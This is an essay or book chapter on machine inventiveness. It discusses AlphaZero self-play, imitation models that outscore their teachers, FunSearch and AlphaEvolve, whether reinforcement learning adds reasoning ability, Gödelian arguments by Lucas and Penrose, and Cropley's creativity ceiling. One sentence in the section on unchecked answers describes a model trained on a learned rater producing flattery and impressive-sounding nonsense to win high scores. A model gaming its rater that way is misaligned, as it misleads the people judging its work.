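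Rarity doesn't make a move good, since beginners play one-in-ten-thousand moves all the time. People can find good rare moves too. Google DeepMind also gives odds of one in ten thousand for Lee Sedol's 78th move in the fourth game, which helped him win his only game of the match.

AlphaGo's successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned without the human games that AlphaGo had started from, so its skill can't be attributed to them. It began with random play, and Quanta Magazine reported that within three days it had invented strategies that human players hadn't discovered in thousands of years. It won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol.

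Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) then extended the method to other games with a program called AlphaZero, described in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*. Its network takes a position and returns a probability *p* for every move and an estimate *v* of the result, where −1 is a loss and +1 is a win. These numbers are random at first, and therefore worthless.

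Before each move, the program simulates many continuations. It prefers moves that the network considers likely, moves that have led to promising positions, and moves it hasn't examined much yet. This search produces a second set of move probabilities, π, which are highest for the moves it examined most. The program plays both sides in this way until the game is over, and the rules of chess determine the result *z*, which is −1, 0 or +1. Training then adjusts the network to make this quantity smaller:

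(*z* − *v*)² − Σ π log *p*

The sum runs over the possible moves, and the full formula has another term that keeps the network's numbers from growing too large. The first part shrinks as the network predicts game results more accurately, and the second shrinks as it gives more probability to the moves that the search preferred. So the network learns to guess immediately what previously took a search to find, and the next search starts from better guesses.

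After four hours of training on thousands of specialised processors, AlphaZero played chess better than Stockfish, a champion program that people had refined over many years. In a 100-game match, AlphaZero won 28 games and drew the rest, although it examined only 80,000 positions per second to Stockfish's 70 million. It had also rediscovered the twelve most popular human openings without seeing any human games.

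Samuel's draughts program had learned from play six decades before AlphaZero, but Samuel had specified which features of the board might matter. AlphaZero had to find those features itself. People still supplied the rules, the goal and the learning method, and they trained a separate network for each game. The inequality for K implies that AlphaZero contains very little information, because a short program that runs for long enough will reproduce it. Everyone who knew the rules and the method already had that information, but none of them could play chess as well as AlphaZero.

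### Outvoting one's teachers

Suppose three advisers each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 60% of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority is right if all three are right or if exactly two are:

0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.216 + 0.432 = 0.648

So the majority is right 64.8% of the time, more often than any single adviser. With 101 such advisers, it is right about 98% of the time. But if all of them copy their answers from the same book, the majority is right only as often as the book. And if each of the three is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right even less often, 35.2% of the time.

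*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) showed that a model can hold this kind of vote by imitating a crowd. Its probabilities match the average of the people it learned from. If it draws its answers from those probabilities, its expected score is the average of theirs, so it can't beat the best of them. But lowering its temperature, a sampling setting, shifts probability towards the most likely options. Near zero, the model always gives its most likely answer, so if 60% of players would find the right move in some position and 40% would blunder, the model finds the right move every time.

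Researchers tested this by training three models on chess games from the website Lichess. The models saw only the text of the moves and the result, not the rules. The first learned from players rated up to 1000, the second from players up to 1300, and the third from players up to 1500. At a temperature of 0.001, the first two played at a level of about 1500, well above anyone they had learned from. Much of the gain came from a small number of positions, presumably those where a weak player is likely to make a losing mistake.

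The third model did not surpass its teachers. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the teachers' games weren't varied enough, and this group's moves did vary the least in positions that occurred often. Voting removes random mistakes, which may be what separates a player rated 1000 from one rated 1500. But random mistakes don't fully explain the gap between 1500 and 2000, because there are good moves that hardly anyone rated 1500 considers. The researchers say their result is no evidence that a model can find solutions that a human expert couldn't devise.

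Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, followed this up with an experiment using invented facts about invented people and places. They simulated 100 experts, each of whom was right about only 20% of the facts, and trained a small language model on what the experts wrote. The model answered over 80% of questions correctly. Most of the experts were wrong about any given fact, but they gave different wrong answers, so the correct answer was still the most common one.

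People often share misconceptions, and a majority vote then favors the misconception. A model may still do well if those who understand a subject write about it more than those who don't, as lawyers presumably do about law. Abreu and colleagues also describe how a model could answer a question that none of its teachers could. If one expert knows which company a woman works for and another knows where that company has its headquarters, a model that learned from both could name the city where her employer is based. This modest example of what Boden calls combining requires two facts that fit together, not a majority vote.

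### Generate, test and select

A language model doesn't have to be right very often if a checker can recognise when it is. Suppose it writes 100,000 variants of a program, and each has a one in ten thousand chance of beating the best program known. The chance that at least one of them does is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)¹⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.99995

Without a checker, the ten or so improvements would be lost among nearly 100,000 failures.

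It helps even more to build on partial successes. If an invention needs ten changes, and the model gets each one right once in a hundred tries, it will get all ten right together about once in 10²⁰ tries. If the checker detects each improvement, the model can keep it and go on to the next change, and the whole invention takes about 1,000 tries. Natural selection works the same way, except that mutations, unlike a language model's changes, aren't educated guesses.

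Google DeepMind used this loop in FunSearch (2023) and AlphaEvolve (2025). People write a program that scores solutions and supply a simple first solution as code. The system shows a language model some of the best programs so far, and the model writes a new one. The system runs and scores the new program, stores it if it is good enough, then repeats the process. In one problem, FunSearch had to choose as many points as possible from an eight-dimensional grid, three points wide in each direction, so that no three lay on a line (lines may wrap around the edges). It found a set of 512 points, while the largest previously known had 496.

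AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method for multiplying two 4×4 matrices, which are square tables of 16 numbers. The ordinary method takes 64 multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2×2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. A 4×4 matrix can be treated as a 2×2 matrix of blocks, so using his method twice, first on the blocks and then within them, takes 7 × 7 = 49. AlphaEvolve found a method for complex numbers that takes 48. Anyone can check it by expanding the formulas and seeing whether they give the right 16 entries. Hassabis calls this the system's own "Move 37 moment".

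Google DeepMind announced it as the first improvement on Strassen's method in this setting in 56 years. But mathematicians soon pointed out that older methods did as well or better on plain numbers. Shmuel Winograd had used this identity in the 1960s:

a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ = (a₁ + b₂)(a₂ + b₁) − a₁a₂ − b₁b₂

Each entry of the answer is a sum of four products, so with this identity it takes two multiplications plus some corrections, or 32 multiplications for all 16 entries before corrections. Each correction depends only on a row of one matrix or a column of the other, so one can calculate it once and reuse it. The corrections take 16 more multiplications, for a total of 48. A refinement from 1970 needs only 46.

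However, the identity relies on a₂b₂ equalling b₂a₂, which is true of numbers but generally false of matrices. AlphaEvolve's method doesn't rely on this, so one can cut a huge matrix into a 4×4 grid of blocks, use the method on the blocks, and use it again inside each block. Every multiplication it saves is then a multiplication of large blocks. Among methods with this property, 48 was a record for complex numbers, although an earlier DeepMind system had reached 47 in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. Researchers in France then found a version with 48 multiplications that doesn't need complex numbers. So AlphaEvolve's method was new to history, but its achievement was narrower than the announcement suggested.

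### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

In FunSearch, the checker selects programs, but the language model does not change. In reinforcement learning, the checker's results are also used to change the model, making it more likely to produce solutions like the correct ones. Such training greatly improved language models at mathematics and programming. It may have taught them to solve new problems, or only made them reliable at problems they could already solve occasionally.

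*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after this training to find out which. It measured pass@*k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. A model that solves a problem with probability *q* on each attempt has a 1 − (1 − *q*)ᵏ chance of solving it within *k* attempts.

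Suppose the original model solves one problem 10% of the time and another 2% of the time. Training raises the first figure to 90% and lowers the second to zero. With one attempt at each problem, the average score rises from 6% to 45%. With 256 attempts at each, the original model almost certainly solves both, and the trained model solves only one.

Yue and colleagues found roughly this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them when given tens or hundreds. In one training run, the score with one attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the score with 256 attempts fell. On the Minerva mathematics test, an original model with 32 billion parameters scored about nine percentage points higher than its trained version at 128 attempts.

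To check whether the original models had merely guessed the right answers, the researchers read one model's solutions to the hardest questions it had solved in one set. For 24 of the 25 questions, at least one solution had valid reasoning. The original model also assigned high probability to the trained model's solutions. The researchers concluded that the training sharpened abilities the model already had. Distillation, in which a model learns from the written reasoning of a stronger one, did add new abilities.

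Sharpening is still very useful. A student who gets a proof right on the first attempt is much better off than one who gets it right once in 256 attempts and can't tell which attempt was right. And even if training adds nothing to what the original model could do, the result isn't necessarily limited to what people can do, because the original model is also a machine and may not have the same limits as people.

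It is also hard to say when an ability was "already there". A program that plays random legal moves will, very occasionally, play chess as well as AlphaZero. If it has about 30 moves to choose from each time, it will play any particular sequence of 40 moves once in 10⁵⁹ games. If we allowed that many attempts, we would have to say that self-play only sharpened what the random player could already do, which is absurd. Yue and colleagues know this, and point out that their original models needed only 128 or 1,024 attempts, which is a practical number, but this makes the difference between sharpening an ability and adding one depend on how many attempts we are prepared to count.

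Their finding is also limited to particular models and fairly short training. They suggest that longer training, better exploration and many rounds of interaction with an environment might change the result. In May 2025 researchers at Nvidia reported that after much longer training, on a wider range of tasks, their model solved some problems that the original model failed to solve no matter how many attempts it had. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues for the same conclusion for training with a curriculum, a planned order of problems.

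The order of training problems plausibly matters. If a model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts and gets eight attempts at it during training, all eight will fail more than 99.9% of the time. The checker then gives them all the same score, so the model learns nothing from the problem. If the model first practises on easier problems of the same kind, its chance on the hard one may rise to one in ten, and at least one of the eight attempts will probably succeed. I expect the dispute to end with both sides partly right: short training mostly makes a model more reliable at what it can already do, but long, well-ordered training can do more than that.

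### When nothing can check the answer

Self-play, FunSearch's loop and reinforcement learning all need something outside the model to detect its errors. For AlphaZero, this was the rules of chess. If it had used its own estimate *v* in place of the real result *z*, then (*z* − *v*)² would have been (*v* − *v*)², which is always zero. Nothing would have corrected a bad estimate, and the program would have gotten better at reaching positions it rated highly for no reason.

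Voting works without a checker, but only if the voters' errors differ enough. If a single model answers a question a hundred times, taking the most common answer removes its random slips. It doesn't remove a misconception the model picked up in training, because it appears in most of the hundred answers.

In much of science and engineering, researchers can check a proposal with a physical test, such as measuring whether a battery holds its charge. But such tests are slow. A computer may score 100,000 programs in a few days, while a laboratory that can test one electrolyte a week gets through 52 a year. If one proposal in ten thousand is an improvement, the laboratory has about a 0.5% chance of finding one in a year. A system that works with such a laboratory needs either to make much better guesses or to have a simulation accurate enough to replace most of the tests.

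Only people can judge stories, theories of history and new fields of research. A second model trained to predict their ratings can score the first model's work quickly. But the first model then learns to produce whatever the second rates highly, which may include flattery and impressive-sounding nonsense that a careful reader would reject.

Hassabis thinks true invention would require a system to invent a game as deep and elegant as Go, not just find a new strategy in Go. A program can easily check that a new game's rules are consistent, that games end, and that neither side has too large an advantage. It is much harder to check whether the game is worth a lifetime's study. People learned that Go was by playing it for thousands of years.

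## Does Gödel's theorem show that human minds exceed every machine?

A critic who gives up the builder argument can still claim that minds have some power no machine could ever have. The best-known attempt to prove this starts from Kurt Gödel's 1931 theorem that, roughly, no fixed set of rules for proving things about whole numbers can prove every truth about them. People seem able to see some of the truths that the rules can't prove. If so, the argument goes, people can't merely be following rules, and so they aren't machines.

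### What Gödel proved

A formal system consists of a language, axioms and rules. The language determines which strings of symbols count as statements, the axioms are statements accepted without proof, and the rules are ways to derive new statements from earlier ones. A proof is a list of statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a rule. The language, axioms and rules must be exact enough for a computer to check any proof, as in Lean. The standard example of a formal system is Peano Arithmetic, whose axioms describe adding and multiplying whole numbers.

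A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. In ordinary logic, anything follows from a contradiction, so an inconsistent system proves every statement in its language, including 0 = 1. A system is complete if, for every statement in its language, it proves either the statement or its negation. Euclidean geometry has a complete set of axioms (Koellner, 2018, *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*). Gödel's first incompleteness theorem shows that no consistent formal system that includes a modest amount of arithmetic is complete.

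Gödel found such a statement by turning claims about proofs into claims about numbers. He gave every statement and every proof a number of its own, much as a computer stores any text as a long string of digits. One can then check by calculation whether *y* is the number of a proof of the statement with number *x*, just as one can check whether *y* is divisible by *x*. For a system F, Feferman (1995), in *Penrose's Gödelian Argument*, gives the Gödel sentence G in essentially this form:

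G: for every number *y*, *y* is not the number of a proof in F of the statement with number *g*

Here *g* is the number of G itself, so G is true exactly if F has no proof of G.

It may seem that no statement could contain its own number, because the number would have to be longer than the statement. Gödel's sentence instead describes how to calculate the number. An English sentence can do something similar, as in this adaptation of an example by the philosopher W. V. Quine:

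"Has no proof when it follows its own quotation" has no proof when it follows its own quotation.

A reader who takes the quoted phrase and writes it after its own quotation gets the very sentence she started with.

Now suppose F proves G. Then some number *n* is the number of that proof. F can do the calculation that confirms this, so it also proves that *n* is the number of a proof of G. This contradicts G, so F is inconsistent. Therefore, if F is consistent, it has no proof of G, and since G is the statement that there is no such proof, G is true. If we assume slightly more than consistency, F can't prove the negation of G either.

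The second incompleteness theorem follows because the argument of the last paragraph is elementary enough to carry out within F. "F is consistent" is also a statement about numbers, namely that no *y* is the number of a proof of 0 = 1. F can therefore prove "if F is consistent, then G". If F could also prove its own consistency, it could prove G, which is impossible if F is consistent. So no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency.

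### Lucas's argument

The Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas gave the argument against machines its classic form. Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, reasons as follows:

1. A machine has a definite number of types of operation and of initial assumptions, so the statements it can produce as true are those that some formal system can prove.
2. A machine that is a complete model of a mind must be consistent and able to do arithmetic.
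3. By Gödel's theorem, the machine's system then has a Gödel sentence, which the machine cannot produce as true.
4. We can see that the sentence is true.
5. Therefore a mind can do something that this machine cannot, and the machine is not a complete model of a mind.
6. The same reasoning works for any machine, so minds are not machines.

A programmer might respond by adding the missing sentence as a new axiom, but this makes a new machine with its own Gödel sentence. She might then program the machine to keep adding Gödel sentences forever. Lucas replies that the instruction for adding them is itself a finite rule, so this machine also corresponds to a formal system and has a Gödel sentence. He compares the dispute to a game in which the mechanist, who believes that minds are machines, must first specify a machine, and Lucas then finds something it can't do.

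### Do we know that the sentence is true?

Hilary Putnam had attacked step 4 in 1960, in reply to an earlier version of the argument. In a passage that Abramson quotes, Putnam points out that he can prove only that a machine's Gödel sentence is true *if* the machine is consistent. The machine can prove that too. To go further, Putnam would have to prove that the machine is consistent, and he is unlikely to be able to do so if it is very complicated.

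Even for a simple system, it can be hard to know whether the system is consistent. Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, and mathematicians have been trying to prove it since 1742. Suppose it is added to Peano Arithmetic as an axiom. If the conjecture is false, some even number is a counterexample. Peano Arithmetic can prove this by checking the finitely many pairs of smaller numbers, so the new system is inconsistent. If the conjecture is true, all the axioms are true and the system is consistent. The system's Gödel sentence is true exactly when the system is consistent, so finding out whether that sentence is true requires finding out whether Goldbach's conjecture is true. Koellner makes the same point with the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how the primes are distributed.

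Lucas answers that the machine is supposed to be a model of a mind, so it is consistent if we are. He admits that Gödel's second theorem prevents a system from formally proving its own consistency, but he thinks a mind can still have good informal reasons to believe it is consistent. His reasons are that we reject contradictions when we notice them, we aren't prepared to say just anything, and we can resolve to remove any inconsistency we find.

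But resolving to remove contradictions doesn't show that there are none left. Lucas mentions naive set theory, a natural way of thinking about collections that turned out to be inconsistent. The mathematicians who relied on it disliked contradictions too. If they had applied Lucas's reasoning to their own system, they would have wrongly declared its Gödel sentence true. And if informal confidence is good enough for people, it is unclear why a machine couldn't have it too. A programmer could let a machine assert things that it has good evidence for but can't prove, including that its own reasoning is probably consistent.

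### Mistakes

Alan Turing discussed what he called the mathematical objection in 1950, eleven years before Lucas's paper. He agreed that any particular machine has limits, but noted that people had only asserted, not proved, that the human mind has none. People often give wrong answers themselves, so he thought they shouldn't be too pleased to catch a machine in an error. He had gone further in a 1947 lecture, arguing that the theorems may show that a machine that never makes mistakes can't be intelligent, but they don't limit the intelligence of a machine that can make mistakes. This reply counts against step 2, because a good model of a mind would sometimes be wrong. Abramson argues that Turing's responses to the objection are straightforward, though other scholars have found them puzzling.

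Turing also remarked that someone who outdoes one machine in this way hasn't outdone all machines at once. Lucas replies that he is asking whether a mind and a machine could be the same, not claiming that minds are superior. He says one difference is enough to show that they aren't the same. As for mistakes, he thinks people's contradictions are like occasional malfunctions, not part of how they are designed to work. He says a fallible machine that corrected itself would still be subject to Gödel's theorem.

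I think Lucas is mistaken here. A machine could answer "yes" whenever someone asks whether a formal system is consistent, then search for a contradiction and change its answer if it finds one. It would be wrong about some systems for a while, but it would change each answer at most once and always end up right. It would therefore end up right about every system's Gödel sentence too. The machine could never confirm that a "yes" was final, and no formal system can prove exactly the statements it settles on, so Gödel's theorem doesn't apply to them. The machine has other limits, such as harder questions about its own final answers. But mathematicians also trust a system until someone finds a contradiction in it, and no one has shown that they do better than this machine.

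### A machine that doesn't know which machine it is

In 1967, the American philosopher Paul Benacerraf raised another possibility, that we may be machines that can't identify their own program. Lucas's game requires the mechanist to name a machine, but she claims only that some machine is equivalent to a mind, and one can have good reason to believe this without knowing which. Even if someone printed out the right program, it might be as complicated as a brain, and we could study it for years without finding out whether it was consistent. Chalmers (1995) observes in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics* that we should expect this if our reasoning is a sound formal system, meaning one that proves only truths, because such a system can't prove its own consistency.

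Gödel had seen this possibility himself. In a 1951 lecture, he drew a more cautious conclusion from his theorems than Lucas later did. He said that either the human mind infinitely surpasses every finite machine, even within pure mathematics, or some mathematical problems are absolutely unsolvable for us. These problems would be about whether certain equations have whole-number solutions. Both alternatives could be true.

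"The human mind" here means an ideal mind with unlimited time and no lapses, because real people will only ever prove a finite number of theorems, which a machine could print from a list. Let K be the set of statements that the ideal mind could prove, and assume they are all true. Suppose some machine can produce exactly the statements in K. By Gödel's theorem, there is a true statement that the machine can't produce, so it isn't in K. Its negation is false, so that isn't in K either. Therefore, if the ideal mind doesn't surpass every machine, some problems are absolutely unsolvable, meaning that even this mind could never settle them.

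Gödel believed that minds surpass machines and that no problem is absolutely unsolvable, but he didn't think he could prove either. He thought both alternatives count against materialism. If there are unsolvable problems, he reasoned, people can't have created mathematics, because "the creator necessarily knows all the properties of his creatures". This repeats the builder argument's mistake, since people invented chess and still don't know whether White can force a win.

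Koellner examines what follows about ideal minds and machines in a formal system with axioms for arithmetic, truth and what an ideal mind can prove. The axioms favor Lucas's side, since they assume that the ideal mind knows every truth of elementary logic, including those with more symbols than there are particles in the observable universe. It also draws the logical consequences of what it knows, is never wrong, and knows that it knows whatever it knows. William Reinhardt proved that Gödel's either-or statement follows from these axioms. He also proved that they are compatible with the existence of a machine that produces exactly what the ideal mind can prove. Timothy Carlson later showed that the ideal mind could even know that there is such a machine. But Reinhardt proved that it can't know that any particular machine is the one. Roughly speaking, an ideal mind could know that it is a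 machine but not which machine it is, as Benacerraf had suggested.

So Lucas's conclusion doesn't follow from Gödel's theorem and these assumptions. He would need another assumption about minds, and Koellner can't find any in Lucas's argument that the axioms don't already include. *Gödel's incompleteness theorem and the Anti-Mechanist Argument*, a 2019 survey, also reports that Gödel and other leading logicians rejected the inference.

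### Penrose's versions

Roger Penrose, a mathematical physicist at Oxford, revived the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and tried to rule out the possibility that mathematicians rely on a program we can't understand. He argued that they would then be trusting obscure rules, whereas every step in mathematics can be reduced to something simple and obvious. But the steps of a proof can be obvious even if the process that finds them isn't. For example, every move a chess player makes follows simple rules, but nobody can explain in detail how her brain chose it.

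In *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), Penrose made a more careful case. He first concluded that mathematicians don't discover truths by using an algorithm they could know to be sound. He then argued that they aren't using an unknowable one either. Any system that captured our reasoning would consist of axioms and rules, he said, and we would surely recognise each as valid, so we would know that the whole system was sound. Chalmers replies that a program that captured our reasoning might simulate an entire brain, with no neat list of axioms to inspect. Logicians can construct axioms and rules that yield the same results, but a single rule might be as complicated as the original program.

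Penrose also had a new argument, which Chalmers says most readers missed because it was near the end of a long chapter. It doesn't require anyone to inspect a program. Suppose I am the formal system F. I know that I am sound, so F is sound. Let F′ be F with the added axiom "I am F". Adding a true statement to a sound system leaves it sound, so F′ is sound too, and I can conclude that its Gödel sentence is true. F′ can't prove its own Gödel sentence. But F′ has all my powers of reasoning and the same supposition to work from, so it should be able to prove whatever I just proved. This is a contradiction, so Penrose concludes that I am not any formal system.

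Chalmers finds no obvious flaw in this argument of the kind that ruins Lucas's. He notes that, strictly, it shows only that I can't *know* that I am F, though even this would be awkward for anyone who hopes brain science will one day tell us which system we are. He mainly objects to the premise that I know for certain that I am sound, because that premise leads to a contradiction on its own, whether or not I am a machine.

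To see why, imagine a perfectly logical woman called Maria who is certain that she is never certain of anything false. Let S be the sentence "Maria is not certain of S". If she were certain of S, S would be false, and she would be certain of a falsehood. She is certain that this never happens, so she concludes that she isn't certain of S. But that conclusion is S itself, so she is now certain of S, which makes S false. This contradiction arises whether or not Maria is a machine. Chalmers adapted the reasoning from a theorem by the logician Martin Löb, at Daryl McCullough's suggestion. He concludes that we may be sound but can't be certain that we are. Penrose blamed the contradiction on the assumption that we are machines, but the assumption that we are certain of our own soundness is enough to produce it.

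Gödel hoped that an adequate solution to paradoxes of this sort would one day yield a proof that minds are not machines, but so far it hasn't. *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II* (Koellner, 2018) builds a system in which sentences about truth and provability can refer to themselves, as the new argument requires, and proves Gödel's either-or statement there as well. *Penrose New Argument and Paradox* reports that no consistent theory can express Penrose's argument in a straightforward way. It also presents a theory in which Penrose's general strategy leads to a sound argument, but describes this argument as implausible because it relies on a pathological feature.

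Solomon Feferman, a leading logician, considered it extremely implausible that the mind works like a computer, but he wrote that Penrose's argument did nothing to support this skepticism. Feferman lists several technical errors in *Shadows of the Mind*. For example, Penrose wrongly claims that a consistent system stays consistent when its Gödel sentence is added as an axiom. One counterexample is Peano Arithmetic plus the false axiom that Peano Arithmetic is inconsistent. This system is consistent, by the second incompleteness theorem. Its Gödel sentence amounts to saying that the system is consistent, which implies that Peano Arithmetic, a part of the system, is also consistent. Adding the Gödel sentence therefore contradicts the false axiom.

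Feferman doesn't think the errors are fatal. His more serious objection is to Penrose's claim that we recognise a system as sound by understanding what it is about and seeing that its axioms are true. Logicians can also show that a doubtful system is consistent if a more trustworthy one is, and they have justified much of mathematics this way. So we can accept a Gödel sentence without the kind of insight Penrose relies on.

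### From mathematics to physics

Penrose went on to argue that if a mathematician's mathematics is beyond computers, some physical process in her brain must be too. Otherwise, a computer could simulate her whole brain, and with it her mathematics. He expects a future theory that unites quantum mechanics with gravity to describe this process. He and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff have proposed that it occurs in microtubules, tiny protein tubes inside nerve cells.

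Chalmers points out that a reader who rejects the Gödelian argument has little reason to believe that physics is non-computable. He adds that if it is mysterious why computations should produce consciousness, it is just as mysterious why quantum processes in microtubules should. Still, nobody has proved that a computer could simulate all of physics, and *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), which argues that machines won't reach human-level general intelligence, rightly calls that claim a conjecture. The brain could therefore use non-computable processes, but Gödel's theorem is no evidence that it does.

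Some physicists have recently extended this reasoning to the universe itself. In *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything*, Faizal, Krauss and colleagues (2025) suppose that a final theory of physics would be a consistent formal system with finitely many axioms. By Gödel's theorem, some truths then couldn't be derived from those axioms, and they suggest that these include facts about the detailed states of black holes. They also cite results such as the proof that no algorithm can decide, for every quantum system, whether there is a gap between its lowest energy and the next. They infer that a complete theory needs "non-algorithmic understanding", which they represent by adding a collection of truths that no algorithm could list. They argue that the universe can't be a simulation, because a simulation is an algorithm. They appeal to Lucas and Penrose to show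 that non-algorithmic understanding is possible. *Implications of Tarski's Undefinability Theorem on the Theory of Everything* (2024) had already claimed that human thought is "either non-algorithmic or inconsistent".

Khan (2026), in *Discussion on the Faizal–Krauss–Shabir–Marino Argument about the Theory of Everything*, considers the 2025 paper important, though he is thanked for his help in that paper's acknowledgements. Redden (2025), in *Provability vs. Execution*, argues that the 2025 paper confuses what a theory can prove with what a process can do. His example is the Game of Life, in which simple rules turn cells on or off at each step depending on their neighbours. No program can tell for every starting pattern whether it will ever settle down, but a laptop can calculate each step in turn for as long as anyone likes. A simulation of the universe would fail only if getting from one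 moment to the next required solving an undecidable problem, and there is no evidence that it does.

Redden is a student writing independently, but his objection seems to me decisive. "Undecidable" also means that no single method works for all of infinitely many cases. It doesn't mean that any particular case is beyond an algorithm, let alone that a person could solve it by insight. Smith and Stocks (2026), in *The Meta-Theory of Everything*, complain that someone who puts non-algorithmic understanding at the foundation of physics is no longer doing physics but something closer to "theology or poetry".

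### Would it limit invention?

Even if Lucas was right, his argument would show only that for every machine there is a sentence about whole numbers that we could see to be true and the machine could not. Lucas described the question that the machine can't answer as niggling, even trivial, and he expected machines to outdo people in many other ways. Engineers, composers and chemists can do their work without knowing whether their own reasoning is consistent. Koellner explicitly sets aside creativity and considers only which mathematical statements a mind can produce.

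Even in mathematics the limit would hardly ever matter. Feferman reports that logicians can formalise the bulk of everyday mathematics in relatively weak systems. So nearly all published theorems have proofs in systems that a machine could use, and the difficulty is finding those proofs. No mathematician does this by generating every possible proof in order. Feferman thinks people succeed through a mixture of rules of thumb, insight and inspiration, for which there are no general rules, and he doubts that machines can share the understanding involved. He may be right, but his doubt doesn't rest on Gödel's theorem, and testing it would mean seeing what machines can find.

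The argument is more relevant to the choice of new axioms. When mathematicians move from Peano Arithmetic to set theory, they can prove statements they couldn't before, and in Boden's terms they have transformed the rules rather than merely explored them. A machine can do some of this by adding the statement that its present system is consistent, then doing the same for the enlarged system, and so on. In 1939 Turing showed that continuing this process beyond infinity in the right way eventually yields every truth with the same logical form as a Gödel sentence. But no mechanical procedure can pick out the right way in all cases. People would have an advantage here only if they could pick it out themselves, however far the process goes, and no one has shown that they can.

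Lucas also granted that a sufficiently complex artefact might stop being predictable from its parts, do intelligent things that nobody had programmed into it, and answer Gödel's question correctly. In that case, he would say that its builders had created a mind and that it was no longer a machine in his sense. So even if his argument is sound, engineers might build something out of valves and relays that is as inventive as they are.

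## Do other proofs of a limit on machine inventiveness succeed?

People have also tried to prove, without Gödel's theorem, that machines can't match human inventiveness. Since 2022, researchers in engineering, management, cognitive science, biology and philosophy have argued this from probability, the limits of data and the complexity of living things.

Human brains provide a quick check on all of these arguments. Brains are physical, evolution produced them without a plan, and they invent. If an argument's premises are as true of brains as of computers, the argument contains a mistake, even if nobody has found it yet. An argument that covers only present methods also doesn't establish a limit on every possible machine.

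### A ceiling of one quarter

In a paper published in the *Journal of Creative Behaviour* in November 2025, David Cropley, a professor of engineering innovation at the University of South Australia, claims to calculate how creative a language model can be. His university announced that the maximum is 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1 (University of South Australia, 2025).

Dolan (2025), in *A mathematical ceiling limits generative AI to amateur-level creativity*, describes the calculation. Cropley starts from the standard definition and multiplies effectiveness, E, by novelty, N, each between 0 and 1. A language model chooses words by their probability. After "The cat sat on the", the word "mat" is effective because it is so probable, but for the same reason it isn't novel. "Growling cloud" would be novel, but it makes no sense. Cropley concludes that in a language model novelty falls as effectiveness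 rises, and he simplifies this to N = 1 − E. Then

creativity = E × N = E(1 − E) = 1/4 − (E − 1/2)²

A square is never negative, so the score can't exceed 0.25, which it reaches when E is 0.5. When E is 0.9, the score is 0.09.

Cropley interprets the number using a scale from psychology with four levels: personal insights, everyday amateur creativity, professional creativity and the work of legendary figures. He places 0.25 on the boundary between amateur and professional. He limits his claim to "current design principles" and says a new architecture could do better.

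Suppose a language model writes a correct proof of a theorem that nobody had proved before. Its effectiveness, E, is 1 because it is correct, and its novelty, N, is 1 because it is new. The proof therefore scores 1, four times the ceiling. Cropley's formula gives it 0, because the formula sets novelty to zero whenever effectiveness is 1. Cropley can't reply that language models never write such proofs, because the formula was supposed to establish that.

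The formula is wrong because it uses one number, the probability of the next word, to measure both whether a text works and whether it is new. If a model gives each word of a 1,000-word text a probability of 0.9, the probability of the whole text is 0.9¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁶. A reader would expect each word after the ones before it, yet almost certainly nobody has ever written this text. Most such texts are new only in a trivial way, but a new proof can also consist of steps that are each unsurprising after the previous one. And after reinforcement learning, a model may give a high probability to a step that appears nowhere in its training data, because steps like it earned rewards.

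Cropley's argument also fails because it would apply equally to human brains. The word "mat" is just as predictable when a person writes it. If a word's effectiveness were its probability in context, the best human writers couldn't score above 0.25 either. Cropley accepts that people can combine great novelty with great effectiveness, so he must be judging their work differently, presumably by reading the whole piece.

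The trade-off is partly real. *CreativityNeuro* (2026) reports ratings of a language model's suggestions for unusual uses of everyday objects, in which originality and usefulness had a correlation of −0.49, where −1 would be a perfect straight-line trade-off. Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Death of the Novel(ty)*, asked 26 professional writers to judge thousands of expressions in short passages of fiction. In text by two open models, rarer wording was less likely to fit its context, and the effect was stronger in the newer and larger model. Human text showed no such effect. This is the best evidence for Cropley's side, since it suggests that people can use unusual wording that still fits its context and that these models were worse at doing so.

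But the same study is also evidence against measuring novelty by rarity. The writers found expressions in the rarest quarter creative only about 9% of the time, and about a quarter of the expressions they found creative were more common than average. One of these was "Even when you're here, you're not here".

Even if novelty always fell as effectiveness rose, the ceiling would depend on how it fell. With N = 1 − E¹⁰ instead of N = 1 − E, for example, novelty still falls from 1 to 0, but slowly at first, and the highest score is about 0.72, at E ≈ 0.79. Cropley's straight line is a simplification, as Dolan points out, and the figure of 0.25 comes entirely from it. *Evaluating LLM Creativity through Long-Tail Performance* (2026) uses the same product of novelty and quality, but measures a model's quality at different levels of novelty instead of assuming it.

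*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes a similar trade-off between creativity and factual accuracy. At low temperature settings a model is accurate but repetitive, and at high ones it is more original but makes more things up. This fairly describes a single answer, but a developer can generate thousands of answers at a high temperature and keep only those that a checker accepts. The answers kept may be both unusual and correct. According to Dolan, Cropley assumed that the model takes the most likely word or samples in a simple way, so his calculation leaves this method out. James Lei, a company director interviewed about the study for Live Science's *Will AI ever be more creative than humans?*, defined creativity as "generation plus selection against a purpose".

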